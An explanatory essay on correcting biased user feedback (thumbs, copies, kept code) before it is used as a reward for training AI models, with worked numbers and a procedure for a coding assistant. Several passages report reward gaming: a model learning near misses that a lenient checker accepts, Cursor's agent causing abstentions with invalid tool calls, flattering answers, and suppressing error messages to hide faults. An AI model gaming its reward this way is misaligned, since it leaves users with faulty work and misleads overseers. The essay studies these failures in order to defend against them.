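A random survey would let the developer estimate how often satisfied users give a thumbs up and dissatisfied users give a thumbs down. The developer picks responses at random, whether or not anyone rated them, and asks the users who received them if they were satisfied. Suppose the log contains a million responses, with 16,000 thumbs up and 20,000 thumbs down, and 400 of 500 surveyed users are satisfied. The estimated response rates are then 16,000 / 800,000 = 2% for satisfied users and 20,000 / 200,000 = 10% for dissatisfied users. Because of sampling error in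 the survey, the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5% to 12%.

The survey already gives the overall satisfaction, so the weights are useful mainly for training on the log or studying groups too small to survey. Response rates can also differ between kinds of answer, as with Meta's hearts, so the developer needs enough survey answers for each kind. People can ignore the survey too, and if annoyed users are more likely to answer, the survey has the same problem in a milder form. Very low response rates also produce huge weights, so at a rate of 0.1%, one accidental thumbs-up counts as a thousand satisfied users.

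### Position and uncopied answers

Dividing a search result's click rate by the share of people who looked at it corrects for differences in how often results are seen. Without tracking anyone's eyes, a company can estimate how much attention each position gets relative to the others by randomly swapping results and comparing how often people click the same result in different positions. When people compare two chatbot answers side by side, randomising which one is on the left is often enough, because any preference for the left then helps both equally.

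Copying is harder to correct because users never record a negative judgement. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. If y is the chance that the user likes it and t the chance that they act, then

P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 0.8, an uncopied answer has a 74% chance of being liked when t is 0.3, but only a 29% chance when t is 0.9. The method trains one model to estimate y and another to estimate t, then uses this formula to decide how much to count each uncopied answer as a success.

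The researchers simulated such feedback on three public datasets and measured how much of the variation in true preferences the reward model explained. On one dataset, the model explained 12% with no correction (treating every uncopied answer as disliked), 6% with inverse-propensity weighting and 31% with the new method. On the other two, weighting did slightly better than no correction, but the new method did far better than either. Weighting alone fails because it still treats uncopied answers as disliked.

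The log records only how often users copy an answer, which is the share of users who like it multiplied by the share of those who then copy it. A copying rate of 24% could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 30% of those copy it, or that 30% like it and 80% of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method estimates both shares correctly, which asking a random sample of users would help to check. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, but a programmer may copy faulty code just to ask someone else what is wrong with it.

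### Auditing by type of response

Measuring bias in user feedback requires a comparison with something other than users' reactions. In an audit, the developer picks responses at random, including those that received no feedback, and has experts judge them without seeing how users reacted. Where possible, the experts should test a response, for instance by running any code it contains, instead of only reading it. Delayed outcomes, such as a returned product or a bug report a month later, can replace some expert judgements, though data on these outcomes is also incomplete.

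The developer then calculates FP and FN separately for each type of response. For the candid answers the rates were 0.05 and 0.40, and for the flattering ones 0.50 and 0.10. Inverting each type with its own rates gives

candid: (0.49 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.80
flattering: (0.74 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.60,

which are the true shares of right answers.

This correction works only if the developer has separated the types of response that matter, so the audit should cover whatever the policy can easily change, such as tone, length, refusals and clarifying questions. The audit also needs enough examples of each type. For example, 100 good and 100 bad flattering answers would be enough to estimate J for flattering answers to within about 0.11. If J is near zero for some type, no correction is possible, and feedback on those responses should not affect the reward.

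An audit also goes out of date. When the checker in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* accepted answers that were nearly right, the model learned to produce near misses, and within about 50 training steps the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Performance could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but it only stopped improving when the checker accepted them on both sides, even though that causes more errors. Developers therefore need to repeat the audit on the new policy's responses during training.

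### Ignoring unclear signals

Some reactions are too ambiguous to correct individually, and the developer may do better to ignore them. The number of signals needed is proportional to 1/J², so discarding reactions helps only if it raises k · J², where k is the share of reactions kept. For example, if using every reaction gives a J of 0.3, k · J² is 0.09. Keeping the clearest 40% with a J of 0.6 raises it to 0.144, but keeping only 20% at the same J lowers it to 0.072.

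This calculation assumes that good and bad responses are equally likely to produce a clear reaction. If the system that reads users' replies recognises warm thanks but abstains on polite complaints, feedback on bad responses will again be missing. A policy can also learn to cause abstentions, as Cursor's agent did by making invalid tool calls. It is therefore safer to ignore an unclear reaction than an unclear or broken response, which should get its own reward.

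### Limiting what errors can do

No audit finds every error, so developers also restrict how strongly the policy can respond to the reward. The most common restriction is a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − λ · KL(π, π₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each response, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

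Suppose training uses a KL penalty with weight λ, and the reward for one response is too high by 0.2. The odds of the model producing that response rather than a correctly scored one become e^(0.2/λ) times what they should be. That factor is 7.4 if λ is 0.1 and 1.2 if λ is 1. But a real advantage of 0.2 has the same effect, so the penalty limits improvement as much as error. The penalty also fails against errors with heavy enough tails. In a product that retrains every few hours, a penalty for moving away from the previous version does not stop small changes from adding up, so the developer should also measure the distance from a fixed earlier version.

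Capping the weight of user feedback limits how much quality the system can sacrifice for approval. Suppose the reward is (1 − w) · h + w · f, where h is a separate measure of quality and f is user feedback between 0 and 1. Raising f can add at most w to the reward, so a change that lowers h by more than w / (1 − w) always lowers the reward. This limit is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.43 for a weight of 0.3. Meta tested both weights for hearts, and helpfulness fell more at the higher one. The cap does not protect against harm that h also fails to detect.

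A developer can also remove the feedback signal from the reward and use it only to rank candidate answers, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's AI characters. In a small study, their predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation had correlated strongly with their preference reward model. They still judged the predictions unfit for direct optimisation because of biases that this correlation had not revealed.

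Developers can limit overoptimisation by stopping training when a measure of quality falls below a threshold. This measure must play no part in training, whether as a reward, as a filter or for choosing examples. For instance, experts could compare the current version with the previous one on 500 new requests, without knowing which is which. The standard error of the win rate would be about 2.2 points, so a win rate of 45% for the current version would be fairly good evidence that the model had got worse. Developers should set the threshold before training, because otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss a bad result when the reward is rising.

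### Accurate labels or more labels

Audits and expert judgements cost money, so a developer may have to choose between many quick ratings and a few careful ones. For random error, Timor and colleagues' rule is to minimise c · σ²(c), the price of a label times its error variance. Two of their cases show that the best choice depends heavily on how the variance falls as the price rises.

- If the variance falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some price, both extremes are good and a middling label is the worst buy. Suppose that a careless label has a variance of 4 and a perfect one costs $10. The product is 0.4 for a 10-cent label, 10 for a $5 label and 0 for the perfect one.
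- If some variance remains at any price, for example because users really do have different tastes, and the rest falls in proportion to 1/c, the cheapest labels are best.

The rule covers only the variance that errors add. When labels are expensive, a small budget also covers few responses, and the differences in quality between them add variance too. To include this, the developer can roughly minimise c · (V + σ²(c)) instead, where V is the variance in quality between responses. For example, if V is 1, the developer might choose between a 50-cent rating with an error variance of 4 and a $5 rating with an error variance of 0.2. The $5 rating is better under the original rule, with a score of 1 against 2, but the 50-cent rating is better once V is included, with a score of 2.5 against 6.

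One experiment suggests caution about relying on quantity to offset errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction, also made by Rad and colleagues, that errors slow learning without changing its outcome. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, added errors to the feedback, and increased the number of attempts per problem. Even with many more attempts, accuracy remained lower than it was without the added errors.

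When user feedback is biased, a few expert labels can be more accurate than many clicks. Suppose that a developer wants to compare two kinds of answer and each label has a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten thousand free clicks with a bias of 0.2 give a typical error of 0.20, almost all of it due to bias. Two hundred unbiased expert labels, split equally between the two kinds, give a typical error of about 0.07. It is therefore sensible for a developer with a limited budget to collect cheap feedback in bulk and pay experts to audit a random sample of it.

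### Choosing a signal for a coding assistant

The following procedure applies these methods to the assistant that wrote the function for reading dates. The numbers are invented.

1. Define success without mentioning feedback. Here it could be that the code does what the programmer asked, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones.

2. List the available signals and what users could know when they gave them. Few programmers rate an answer, and most who do haven't run the code yet. A decision to keep the code for a day is more informative, but only about faults that appear within a day.

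3. Audit a random sample. Engineers run 600 of the assistant's functions and find that 420 work, 120 crash and 60 have a hidden fault, such as silently skipping some dates. They then check how often users approved of each kind.

| Signal | Code that works | Code that crashes | Code with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, among users who rated | 80% | 30% | 78% |
| Thanks, or a move to the next task | 75% | 15% | 77% |
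| Code kept for a day | 85% | 20% | 83% |

4. Look for the cheapest way to raise each signal. Kept code distinguishes working code from crashes well, with a J of 0.65. But if the assistant turns a crash into a hidden fault, for instance by suppressing the error message, the chance that users keep the code rises from 20% to 83%. Fixing the fault raises it only two points further, to 85%.

5. Correct the signal or restrict it. No reweighting can recover hidden faults from these signals, so the developer combines kept code, at a weight of 0.3, with automatic tests on unusual dates. The system ignores cases where the programmer closed the window and the project shows no later activity. It gives broken attempts a negative reward and charges a small cost for each clarifying question.

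6. Keep one measure out of training. Each week, engineers run the current assistant's code on 200 new requests. If the share with hidden faults rises above a limit chosen in advance, the developer stops training and returns to the previous version.

7. Repeat the audit after every substantial change in the assistant's behaviour. If it starts writing longer functions or adding more error handling, the percentages in the table may no longer hold.
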